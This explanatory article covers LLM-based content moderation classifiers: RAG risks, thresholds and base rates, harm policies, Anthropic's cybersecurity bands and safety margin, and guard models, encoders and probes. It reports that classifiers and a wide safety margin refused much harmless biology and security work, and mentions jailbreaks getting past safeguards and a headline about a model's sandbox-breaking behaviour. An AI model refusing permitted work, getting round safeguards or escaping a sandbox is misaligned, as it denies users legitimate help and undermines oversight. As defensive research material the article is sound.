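# Content moderation classifiers built on language models: how well they work and what else they can be used for

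## What a content filter does in a question-answering system

A content moderation classifier is a program that reads a piece of text and assigns it to a category, such as harmful or harmless, on-topic or off-topic. Websites have run simple versions over comments and account names since the 1990s. Operators of AI question-answering systems now place classifiers around the large language model that writes the answers, to check what the model receives and produces. An LLM classifier is either a language model itself or a small model that reads a language model's internal states. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran with the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes such a model's one job as reading content, deciding whether it is safe and, if it is unsafe, naming the policy it breaks. The classifier does not chat with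 the user or answer questions.

### The path of one question

Suppose a hospital's website has an assistant that answers patients' questions. In this invented example, the assistant receives 100,000 questions a day. Of these, 100 are harmful, such as requests for help poisoning a relative, and 3,000 are off-topic, such as homework problems and football scores. The other 96,900 are the kind the hospital built the assistant to answer.

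Suppose a patient asks a hospital's question-answering system whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets. The system searches the hospital's leaflets and picks out the passages that best match the question. It puts those passages and the question into one prompt for a language model, which writes the answer a word or a piece of a word at a time. Engineers call this design retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It suits a hospital because the answer can be based on leaflets that pharmacists have checked, and staff can change a leaflet without retraining the model.

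A classifier can check the question before the search starts. Blocking a question at this point avoids running the search and the later steps. But the classifier has the least evidence at this stage, since an innocent-looking question can still lead to a harmful answer.

The filter next checks the retrieved passages. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, part of the documentation for the company's filtering software, describes a check that can reject a passage before it reaches the model or alter it, for example by masking sensitive data. Even a hospital's own leaflets are worth checking, because a leaflet on overdoses contains facts that a poisoner could use, and models repeat material from the passages they are given. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five openly available models on harmful questions, supplying the passages directly so that search quality could not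 affect the results. Llama 3.1 8B answered 6.4% of the harmful questions correctly with no passages and 41.3% with a passage that contained the answer. For Ministral 3 8B the figures were 26.0% and 90.7%. Random harmless passages lowered every model's rate to 3.2% or less, so a longer prompt does not by itself explain the rise. All the passages came from Wikipedia, and nobody had planted anything in them. The five models are small, and the strongest commercial models may give fewer harmful answers. The paper left those out because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

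*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) studied eleven models and found that even a safe model given safe documents can produce unsafe text. Later evidence is mixed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser gave five models passages that were on the topic of a harmful question but did not contain its answer. The rate of unsafe answers rose in Qwen 2.5 7B and rose slightly in Phi-4, while the other three models stayed near their usual rate or fell below it.

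A classifier can check the answer either once it is finished or as the model writes it. Waiting for the finished answer means holding the text back from the patient, and Artificial Analysis lists this delay among the main drawbacks of checking answers. Operators can also combine checks. For example, an exchange classifier checks the answer together with the question that produced it, and in a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute passes only suspicious items to one that needs more.

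The amount of text a classifier sees at each point can change its verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models as safety classifiers on more than 6,000 harmful questions, first alone and then with harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages did not change how harmful the questions were, but adding them flipped the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those flips turned a right verdict into a wrong one. When the models judged answers instead, the flip rate was 8.4%. Most of the effect appeared with just one passage attached. These results suggest that the hospital would do better to show its question classifier only the question and check the passages separately.

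### Trained refusals and external filters

The answering model usually has its own safeguard, because its developer trains it to decline harmful requests before release. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, lists the usual methods: training on human preferences between answers, training on examples of harmless behaviour, and removing harmful text from the training data. Developers apply these methods before anyone asks the model a question, whereas a filter runs while people are using it.

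The difference matters in practice to the hospital, which probably rents its answering model from another company and cannot retrain it. The hospital can, however, quickly put a classifier in front of the model and update it independently. She and colleagues give these same reasons for the popularity of external filters. A filter can also enforce rules that the model's developer never considered. For example, the hospital may want to turn away football questions, which no developer trains a general-purpose model to refuse. A classifier also produces a numerical score that the hospital can log, count and adjust, whereas a refusal is only text in the chat.

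Trained refusals are still worth keeping alongside a filter, because every filter misses some harmful questions and a model without trained refusals would answer them. The filter is useful too, because the RAG results above show that trained refusals can fail when the prompt contains the harmful answer. Two safeguards help most when they fail on different questions, but an LLM classifier is built from the same kind of model as the one it checks and shares some of its weaknesses. The second safeguard also adds expense and delay to every question, including the 99,900 harmless ones the hospital gets each day.

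### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most classifiers produce a score, typically between 0 and 1, that rises with the likelihood of harm. The operator picks a threshold, and any score above it counts as a flag. What happens next (a refusal, a warning, a human review) is a separate decision. Each item that passes through the classifier ends up in one of four boxes:

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it through |
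|---|---|---|
| **Truly harmful** | Catch (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| **Truly harmless** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct pass (true negative) |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026), a paper on training classifiers for long conversations, uses both definitions. Some publications instead report specificity, the share of harmless items let through, so a specificity of 98% is a false positive rate of 2%. Lowering the threshold for flagging an item raises both recall and the false positive rate, so adjusting it cannot improve both.

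Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, or catches divided by catches plus false alarms. People often confuse it with the false positive rate because both involve false alarms, but the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that are flagged. When harm is rare, a filter can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision. Precision therefore also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is truly harmful before filtering. At the hospital, the base rate is 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%, so a false positive rate of 1% would produce 999 false alarms, about ten times the number of harmful questions.

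Real base rates vary with the service and with what the operator counts as harmful. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's moderation model. In a random sample of the company's traffic, 3.4% of items were in at least one undesired category. Single categories were far rarer, with self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. The hospital's invented rate of 0.1% is within this range.

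In practice, "truly harmful" means that people who checked the item against a policy judged it harmful, and people disagree about such judgments.

### From word lists to Llama Guard

The oldest filters are lists of forbidden words. They are fast and take little computing power, and an operator can see exactly why they blocked a text. But they ignore context. In April 1996, AOL's profanity filter kept residents of the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts with the internet provider because the town's name contains an obscene word. Similarly, a hospital system that blocked sexual words would block questions about breast screening. Operators can add exceptions to the list, but this fixes such errors one at a time.

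Toxicity classifiers replaced word lists with learning from labelled examples. *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), a study from the Wikimedia Foundation and Google's Jigsaw unit, used about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. At least ten people judged whether each comment was a personal attack. The classifier used short runs of characters instead of whole words, which probably made it more tolerant of odd spellings. It learned better from the share of readers who saw an attack than from the majority verdict, so the disagreement among readers was informative. The study then ran the classifier over 63 million comments, with a threshold chosen to balance precision and recall, and judged its labels to be as good as the pooled opinion of three paid readers. Attacks made up about 1% of a random sample of comments.

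In 2017 Jigsaw made a toxicity classifier called Perspective available to any website, and by 2021 it was handling about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop, a technology news site. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, citing advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Toxicity is only part of what can go wrong in a conversation with an AI system. A polite request for help with self-harm, for example, is not toxic in the way a rude comment is. Markov and colleagues describe an OpenAI model, built from a GPT language model, that gave a separate score for each of eight categories, including sexual content, violence and self-harm. Its policy exempted medical and sex education material from the sexual category, which a word list cannot do. The team also trained the model on OpenAI's own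 traffic. Harmful content was rare there, so people mainly labeled items that the current version scored as likely harmful or as uncertain. About 40% of these items contained something undesired, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen ones.

Whether the new model or Perspective did better depended on whose labels were used. Both were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1. On violence in OpenAI's own test set, the new model scored 0.74 and Perspective 0.52. On Jigsaw's toxic comment data, Perspective led by 0.98 to 0.93. A classifier looks best on the policy it was built for, so published rankings partly reflect the choice of test set.

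OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within a day users had found jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer what its safeguards should block. On December 6, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman (2022), in *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking*, proposed that a second, fully separate language model should vet each prompt before ChatGPT receives it. If this evaluator answers "yes", the prompt goes on to ChatGPT; if it answers "no", the user gets an error message. The evaluator was also ChatGPT, instructed in plain English to play a suspicious safety engineer. It needed no labelled examples or training, and Armstrong and Gorman expected it to improve as language models did. On the blog of their company, Aligned AI, they estimated a 95% chance that someone would break this exact version within a week and a 70% chance that variants would prove useful for AI short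 of superintelligence.

Commenters on the post did break it. One also tried four requests that seemed harmless, including a retelling of *Beowulf* as a television theme song, and the evaluator rejected all four. Another pointed out that OpenAI already appeared to be running a separate moderation model, so using a second model was not new. The proposal added the use of a general-purpose model that takes its policy in plain words. The 70% bet looks good in hindsight.

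A year later Meta turned that idea into a trained product. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) argued that existing moderation tools had a fixed policy, could not be retrained by outsiders, and did not distinguish between what a user asks and what an AI system replies. Llama Guard was an early guard model, a language model trained specifically to classify questions and answers against a safety policy. Its prompt contains the policy as a numbered list of categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the violated categories. Operators can use the probability it gives to that first word as a score and set a threshold on it.

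The Meta team altered some training examples so that the model would follow the policy in the prompt rather than one it had memorised. They took a harmful text, deleted the category it violated from the policy, and changed the correct label to "safe". On Meta's own test questions, Llama Guard scored 0.945 on the precision-recall measure, against 0.764 for OpenAI's tool and 0.728 for Perspective, but it had the home advantage already described. The results on other people's data are more informative. With OpenAI's categories pasted into its prompt, Llama Guard scored 0.847 on OpenAI's test set, just under the 0.856 of OpenAI's own tool, and adding two to four examples per category raised its score to 0.872. On ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations that none of the tools had trained on, it had the highest score, but only 0.626.

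### Two meanings of dual use

A dual-use request is a question whose answer helps both legitimate and harmful work. For example, someone might ask the hospital's assistant which common medicines are dangerous together. A carer sorting a parent's pills and a poisoner could both ask this in the same words. The classifier's only input is the text, so the hospital has to decide in advance how its policy will treat everyone who asks.

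A dual-use classifier is built for one purpose, such as safety, but can serve another, such as censorship. "Content moderation classifiers have many uses," Markov and colleagues wrote in 2022, giving the example of filtering training data for new language models. Other uses are less welcome. A hospital might flag questions about self-harm so that it can show patients a helpline number. If it stored those flags with names, an insurer that obtained them would have a list of patients who had asked about self-harm.

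## Writing the policy: what to block and what to allow

A classifier learns what counts as harmful from a written policy in its prompt, or from examples that people labelled according to such a policy. If a hospital's policy says to block every mention of an overdose, even a perfectly trained classifier will turn away a parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets, and tests based on the same policy will count that refusal as correct.

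A vague policy can also lead labelers to disagree, which limits how closely a classifier can match them. If two pharmacists label the same 1,000 questions and disagree on 100 of them, no classifier can agree with both on more than 900, because any verdict on the other 100 contradicts one of them. A clearer policy might reduce the disagreement, but collecting more labels from the same pharmacists would not.

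Short definitions of harm categories seem to leave many cases unclear. *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, Meta's documentation for a later version of Llama Guard, compares that model with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 had Meta's list of harm categories in its prompt but had not been trained on Meta's labelled examples. It wrongly flagged 15.2% of the safe answers in Meta's English test, compared with 4.0% for Llama Guard 3. This may be partly because GPT-4 is a general-purpose model, but the rest of the gap probably comes from distinctions that Llama Guard 3 learned from the examples and that the list did not spell out.

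### From a list of harms to a usable rule

The policy's writers first list the harms that the service could plausibly contribute to. For the hospital, these include poisoning, self-harm and leaked patient records, but probably not counterfeit banknotes. The writers then define each harm, stating what to allow as well as what to block.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines what answers may and may not contain in a safety test from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. An answer may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. The self-harm definition leaves out smoking and extreme sports, because people don't do them in order to injure themselves. The defamation definition permits damaging falsehoods about people who have been dead for at least 25 years. An earlier version, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from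 MLCommons* (2024), also listed what was out of scope, such as littering and speeding, and gave rules for content that fits two categories.

The next step is to add hard cases on both sides of the line, because obvious cases don't show where it is. "How do I kill head lice?" sounds violent but is harmless, while a polite question about which tablets a person would not taste in tea is alarming. When Meta trained Llama Guard 3 to detect attacks through code, it chose safe examples close to the unsafe ones to reduce false alarms. It also added harmless questions that language models tend to refuse.

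Several people then label the cases separately and compare results. A disagreement may come from a slip or an unclear rule. Ghosh and colleagues give their labellers guidance meant to reduce such disagreements. The labellers judge by the policy rather than their own beliefs, and they generally treat truly ambiguous content as benign. If they cannot decide, they send the item for further review. A character in a story may say things that the AI system may not say to a user directly. General knowledge of the kind a search engine returns is acceptable unless the user shows malicious intent, but obscure information that would enable a crime is not acceptable even if the user seems innocent.

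The writers add a ruling to the policy for each disputed case, and people label the examples again. Some disagreements remain because the labellers have different priorities. For example, one pharmacist may worry most about poisoners and another about frightened parents. Someone at the hospital then has to decide which concern comes first and record the decision.

### The MLCommons hazard list

Few operators write their policy from scratch. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on 13 categories from an MLCommons list and added a fourteenth for code interpreter abuse, which means misusing a tool that lets a model run programs. Llama Guard 4 also uses the list with that addition, according to NVIDIA. The groups below follow Ghosh and colleagues, whose version of the list has 12 hazards and puts voting information under specialised advice.

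| Group | Categories in Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Other harm | Non-violent crimes; defamation; privacy; intellectual property; hate |
| Harm that depends on the service | Specialised advice; sexual content |
| Separate in Llama Guard 3 | Elections; code interpreter abuse |

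A shared list saves work, and *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) argues that a public standard, unlike a home-made list, also makes verdicts comparable across systems.

Meta defines an answer as unsafe if it contains specialised medical advice, but giving such advice is a large part of what the hospital's assistant does. Ghosh and colleagues let operators drop this category if it does not suit their service, but the hospital would then have no check on bad advice. Their own definition accepts medical advice that comes with a disclaimer, and it tells labellers not to judge accuracy. An answer with the wrong dose would therefore pass if it ended by telling the patient to consult a pharmacist, and an answer with the right dose would fail if it had no disclaimer.

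Other researchers have changed the specialised advice category. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) follows the MLCommons list but omits this category on the grounds that it lacks a clear definition. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe* widens it to cover other harms that take the form of advice. Two systems can therefore both be described as following MLCommons and still classify a question about blood pressure tablets differently. The list was meant to make systems comparable, but it does this least well for medical advice, which is the comparison a hospital most needs.

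The list also leaves out off-topic questions, such as those about football scores or homework, because they aren't hazards. Some categories depend on facts that a classifier may not have. Meta notes that judging defamation, intellectual property and election claims can require current knowledge, and it recommends more complex systems where those categories matter. The hospital can keep most of the general list, but it has to write its own rules for medicines.

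### Anthropic's four bands for cybersecurity

Computer security is harder to divide into allowed and blocked, because defenders and attackers use many of the same skills. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with unusually broad classifiers. Anthropic later published the four bands that it had trained the cybersecurity classifiers to distinguish:

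| Band | Reason for the band | Examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Creating ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Professionals do this work daily, but it imitates an attack | Authorised break-in tests; writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw | Block until better access controls exist |
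| Low-risk dual use | Use leans towards defence | Scanning publicly reachable systems; finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Little or no chance of abuse | Fixing known flaws; installing updates; taking malware apart to study it | Allow; treat a block as a likely error |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly do some of the things in the prohibited band, such as moving data out of a network. It blocks them anyway because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks. This is a judgement that blocking them does more good than harm, and a security team that needs one of those functions could reasonably object.

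In the high-risk band, the same request can be legitimate from one person and not from another. If the hospital hires a firm to try to break into its appointment system, the firm's request for help could match a blackmailer's word for word. The firm has a signed contract, but that isn't in the text. OpenAI has published an example in which a user asks one of its models to demonstrate an attack on a publicly known software flaw. The model's default version blocks the request or offers a defensive alternative. For a user in OpenAI's verified-access programme, the model builds the demonstration.

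Anthropic sorts the work of finding software flaws into two bands, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaws. If they could, Fable 5 is allowed to look for them, because Anthropic argues that defenders generally gain more than attackers when someone finds and reports a flaw. Anthropic puts flaws that only Fable 5 could find in the high-risk band, since a criminal could not get that help elsewhere.

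A line that depends on the abilities of rival models will need frequent revision. In the next version, announced in *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic allowed the model to look for flaws but still redirected break-in tests, exploit writing and the scanning of compiled programs to other models. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model after that, Fable 5.2, also blocks break-in tests and exploit writing.

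### The safety margin

Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless, a band that its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the safety margin. Classifiers make mistakes, particularly near the boundary between blocked and allowed requests. If that boundary lies well inside harmless territory, a request that narrowly slips past is still probably harmless. An operator can create a margin by lowering the classifier's threshold or by putting borderline topics on the blocked side of the policy.

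The margin also limits the damage from some jailbreaks. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that it should have declined to look for. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so it concluded that the technique had only unlocked behavior within the margin. The company then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

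Suppose a narrow boundary catches 80 of the hospital's 100 harmful questions a day and wrongly blocks 100 harmless ones, while a wider boundary catches 95 and wrongly blocks 1,100. The wider boundary catches 15 more harmful questions but blocks 1,000 more harmless ones, or about 67 for each additional catch. That is probably a bad trade for a hospital, because a poisoner could find much of the same information on the leaflet that comes with the medicine, and a patient who gets no answer may take the wrong dose.

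Anthropic faced different stakes with Fable 5 because, by its account, the underlying model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. It therefore made the margin much larger than in any earlier release. Anthropic expected this to frustrate users, but it wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available instead of holding the whole model back while it refined the classifiers. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement, reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both harmful and harmless requests, so it does not measure the size of the margin. Biologists were heavily affected, which an average can hide.

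A less obvious problem with a wide margin is that it makes the published policy a poor guide to what the system does. A security worker can read in the policy that scanning public systems is low-risk, ask for help with a scan, and still be blocked.

### Rewriting the biology policy

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) explains that a narrower block was hard to define because beneficial research can involve dangerous pathogens and toxins. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic also judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could not get elsewhere, and it warned that sophisticated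 actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

The company narrowed the block by rewriting the classifier's constitution, a written list of allowed and disallowed content used to generate training examples. Over several weeks, its staff described the benign uses in detail and got feedback from experts inside and outside the company. They then retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised text and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful content and dual-use research while letting more benign questions through.

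Fable 5 could now help with laboratory results, symptoms and school biology. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related switches to Opus 5 fell by about 85%, which shows that the first version had blocked a lot of harmless material. The announcement's word "generally" is vague for such an important check. The announcement also gave no matching figure for harmful requests missed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new version misses more of them.

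Smaller operators can also benefit from working in this order. The staff changed the written rules first and then regenerated the examples from them, which kept the classifier consistent with the policy. If they had only raised the threshold, the classifier would have let through the lowest-scoring flagged content of every kind, whether or not an expert considered it benign.

### A draft policy for medication questions

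The hospital's assistant needs rules for a subject close to toxicology. A first draft might read:

1. Allow questions about what a medicine does, its usual and maximum dose, its side effects and how to take it.
2. Allow questions about which medicines, foods and drinks a patient should not combine.
3. Answer questions about an accidental overdose with emergency contacts first, then the advice in the hospital's leaflets.
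4. Block requests for an amount or combination that would injure someone, or for ways to give a person medicine without their knowledge.
5. If the user mentions wanting to die or to hurt themselves, give no dose information and show the crisis line.
6. Refer any request to change a prescribed dose to a pharmacist or doctor.

The draft covers most ordinary questions, including the one about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets, and it replaces the MLCommons disclaimer test with rules about content. But labellers would soon find cases the draft does not settle.

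In one such case, a woman says her father has dementia and spits out his tablets, and she asks whether she can crush them into his yoghurt. Line 1 allows questions about how to take a medicine, but line 4 blocks giving medicine without the person's knowledge. Carers sometimes hide medicine in food with a doctor's agreement, and crushing certain tablets is dangerous, so a bare refusal could leave the father worse off. The hospital could add an exception that sends such questions to a pharmacist, but it would first have to decide whether the assistant may say which tablets are safe to crush.

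Another user asks, with no explanation, how much paracetamol is too much. Line 1 of the draft allows stating the maximum dose, and line 4 blocks stating an amount that would injure someone. The user may have lost count of the tablets they took for a toothache, may be a worried parent, or may be thinking of suicide. One pharmacist might give the maximum daily dose and the emergency number, while another might first ask whether anyone has taken too much. Both responses are sensible, and the draft gives a labeller no reason to prefer either.

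### Whether text can reveal intent

The paracetamol question raises the objection that no policy about text can distinguish a carer from a poisoner when both type the same words, however well the classifier is trained. Suppose 1,000 people ask the hospital an identical question and two of them mean harm. Blocking the question wrongs 998 people to avoid helping two dangerous ones, so it is worthwhile only if answering a dangerous person does more than 499 times as much damage as refusing a harmless one.

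The objection is correct about identical text, but a policy can often ignore intent and consider what the answer would add to what the user could easily find elsewhere. A poisoner gains almost nothing from a maximum dose printed on the packet, so the hospital can allow the question whoever asks. The MLCommons rule on common knowledge and Anthropic's distinction between flaws that many models can find and flaws that only Fable 5 can find both work this way. Intent still matters when an answer is both valuable and hard to get elsewhere. Asking users to explain themselves in the chat helps little, because the classifier cannot check what they type.

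Verifying users supplies some of the context that the chat lacks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a program that gives vetted security professionals access to models with fewer blocks, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* does something similar for selected research institutions. Vetting lowers the chance that the person asking means harm. If only one in 100,000 verified pharmacists meant harm, blocking the question for them would make sense only if one harmful answer did about 100,000 times as much damage as one refusal.

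Verification still establishes who someone is more reliably than what they intend. A vetted employee can turn dishonest, and someone can steal an account. Verification also has drawbacks for honest users. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the version of the model for vetted users, the company keeps data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, with exceptions for some customers. OpenAI's programme is open only to institutions that already have service agreements with it, so researchers working alone can't use it.

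The reply is therefore strong for professions with employers, licences and contracts that an operator can check. The hospital could apply a looser policy to its own pharmacists, who already sign in to staff accounts. The reply is much weaker for patients. Many would not sign in to ask about an embarrassing medicine, and those who did would leave a record linking their names to their questions. The hospital has to judge patients' questions by content alone, so it must give the daughter with the yoghurt the same answer it would give a stranger who typed identical words.

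## Choosing and training a classifier

The hospital's draft policy has six lines, and a capable language model can apply them with little extra machinery. A language model writes by giving a raw number, called a logit, to every token it could produce next, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The higher the logit, the likelier the token. To turn the model into a classifier, the operator puts the policy and the patient's question into one prompt and asks for a verdict of one word, "safe" or "unsafe". The filter compares the logits of those two words and ignores the rest of the vocabulary:

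score = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

Here u is the logit of "unsafe", s is the logit of "safe" and e is about 2.718. The score lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the difference u − s. It equals σ(u − s), where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Suppose the question about ibuprofen and blood pressure tablets gets logits of 1.2 for "unsafe" and 3.4 for "safe", which gives a gap of −2.2 and a score of 0.10. A question about which tablets a person would not taste in tea might get 2.9 and 1.5, which gives a gap of 1.4 and a score of 0.80. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the second question, while a threshold of 0.08 flags both.

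A classifier's score partly reflects the mix of examples in its training, where harmful text is usually far more common than it is among, for example, questions asked at a hospital. A score of 0.80 therefore does not mean that four out of five questions with that score are harmful, and operators have to choose the threshold by running the classifier on real traffic.

### Five kinds of classifier

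The hospital can get such a score from five kinds of classifier. They differ most in how much access they need to the answering model and in how hard it is to change the policy afterwards.

| Kind | What the operator needs | Cost of a check | What it does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard model | A server or hosted service; labelled examples if the policy is unusual | Moderate: one run of a model with billions of parameters | Common harms close to its training policy |
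| General model with a written policy | A clear policy | Highest, above all if the model writes out its reasoning | Unusual rules and rules that change often |
| Small encoder | Labelled examples for each new category | Low | Large volumes of text and fixed categories |
| Probe | The answering model's internal states; labelled examples | Almost nothing | Checking an answer token by token |
| Self-assessment | A way to add an instruction after each answer, and preferably to train the answering model | Low | Sorting finished conversations for review |

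Fine-tuned guard models are a common starting point because they are already trained. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds a "controversial" label to Llama Guard's "safe" and "unsafe", for content that some policies allow and others forbid. An operator can then choose whether to treat controversial content as safe or unsafe without retraining the model.

A ready-made guard model also works best on the kind of text it was trained on. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared many classifiers by F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. F1 equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a classifier with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 72%. Llama Guard 3 scored 98.9% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, but 53.1% on ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations where the first Llama Guard also did poorly.

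A general model that takes its policy from the prompt, as Armstrong and Gorman's evaluator did, has no such tie. Some models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, fall between the two kinds. It is an openly available guard model trained to read whatever policy the operator supplies and to reason in writing before giving a verdict. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, general models told to reason first had uneven results on harmful questions. GPT-4o averaged 77.2%, about the same as the best guard model that doesn't reason first, and Claude 3.5 averaged 59.3%. Both models date from 2024, so current general models would probably do better.

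A forum post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, argues that spotting misuse is an ability like any other, so stronger general models should be better at it. It reports relatively good results from a basic prompt. Some of Wang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model as classifiers and tested each on harmful questions before and after training. Training raised the F1 of the half-billion-parameter version by 39 points, from 37.4% to 76.6%, but the gain was only 24 points at 3 billion parameters and 12 points at 7 billion. If the trend continues, a much larger model would gain little from training on common harms. However, the smallest version, once trained, still beat GPT-4 with reasoning, which averaged 69.5%. An operator with good labels and little money can therefore get good results from a small model.

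### GLiGuard and the case for small models

Most guard models are built to generate text, although their job is only to pick a label. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier from the company Fastino Labs that assigns labels without generating text. GLiGuard is an encoder, a model that reads a whole text at once, so its representation of each word can draw on the words before and after it. It has 0.3 billion parameters, compared with 7 to 27 billion for the other guard models tested in the paper.

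GLiGuard's input lists the possible labels, each preceded by a marker, followed by the text to check. After one pass through the encoder, a small network turns the internal state at each marker into a logit. The same formula as before then weighs "safe" against "unsafe". The 14 categories of harm each get a separate sigmoid, because one text can belong to several. If the model finds any category of harm in a question, the final verdict becomes "unsafe" even if the score for "unsafe" was low. This rule can increase both the number of harmful questions caught and the number of false alarms, but it can't reduce either.

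GLiGuard averaged an F1 of 87.7% on five sets of questions. The best guard in the comparison, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, averaged 89.4%. Two much larger guards scored lower than GLiGuard, with the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 averaging 82.5% and the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma 69.6%. GLiGuard also processed up to 16 times as many texts in the same time. These results come from GLiGuard's maker, and GLiGuard had an advantage on one of the five sets, WildGuardTest, because it was trained on the companion set WildGuardTrain. Even so, the results give little reason to choose a 27-billion-parameter guard for its size alone.

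The savings come with two drawbacks. An operator can switch GLiGuard's existing tasks on and off in the input, but adding a new rule, such as one about hiding medicine in food, would probably require new training examples. An encoder is also better suited to checking finished text than text that is still being written. Each new word can change its representation of all the earlier ones, so checking an answer as the model writes it means rereading the whole answer each time.

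### Training from a constitution

Guard models, encoders and probes all need labelled examples, and a new service has few. Harmful examples are slow to collect from real traffic. At the hypothetical hospital's base rate of 0.1%, labellers would have to read about 1,000 random questions to find one.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a way to produce the examples from the policy instead. The policy, called a constitution, distinguishes between similar topics. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but blocks recipes for mustard gas. A language model writes many questions and answers for every class of content in the constitution. Anthropic then translates them into other languages and rewrites them in other styles, including those of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier does not learn to recognise only one way of writing. It trains the classifier on the results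 and on a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor, which helps to limit false alarms.

For the hospital, each line of the draft policy would become a class. A model could write several hundred questions for the line that allows questions about maximum doses, and as many for the line that blocks questions about amounts that would injure someone. It would then rewrite them in the languages the patients speak, with the misspellings and missing words common in phone typing. Pharmacists should read a sample before training begins, because a model that misapplies a rule will produce hundreds of wrongly labelled examples.

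The last step is calibration, which means setting the threshold on ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) sets most of its thresholds so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. An operator can do this by scoring 100,000 ordinary conversations and putting the threshold just below the hundredth-highest score. The conversations don't need labels as long as harmful ones are much rarer than 0.1%. That is true of the weapons questions Anthropic was concerned with, but not of the hospital's questions. There, 100 in 100,000 are harmful, so a perfect classifier would reach the 0.1% limit with correct refusals alone. The hospital would have to label at least the highest-scoring questions to see how many of the refusals were mistakes.

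Anthropic reported in February 2025 that its classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Synthetic examples probably account for some of the remaining errors, since a model prompted to write patients' questions will not produce everything that real patients ask. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve classifiers.

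### How the streaming probe works

A probe avoids most of the cost by using work that the answering model has already done. As the model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which encode what the model has computed about the text so far. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the score for token t is

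zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

where ψₜ is the list of activations from all layers at that token, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Single tokens are noisy, so during training the probe averages the scores of the latest 16:

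mₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

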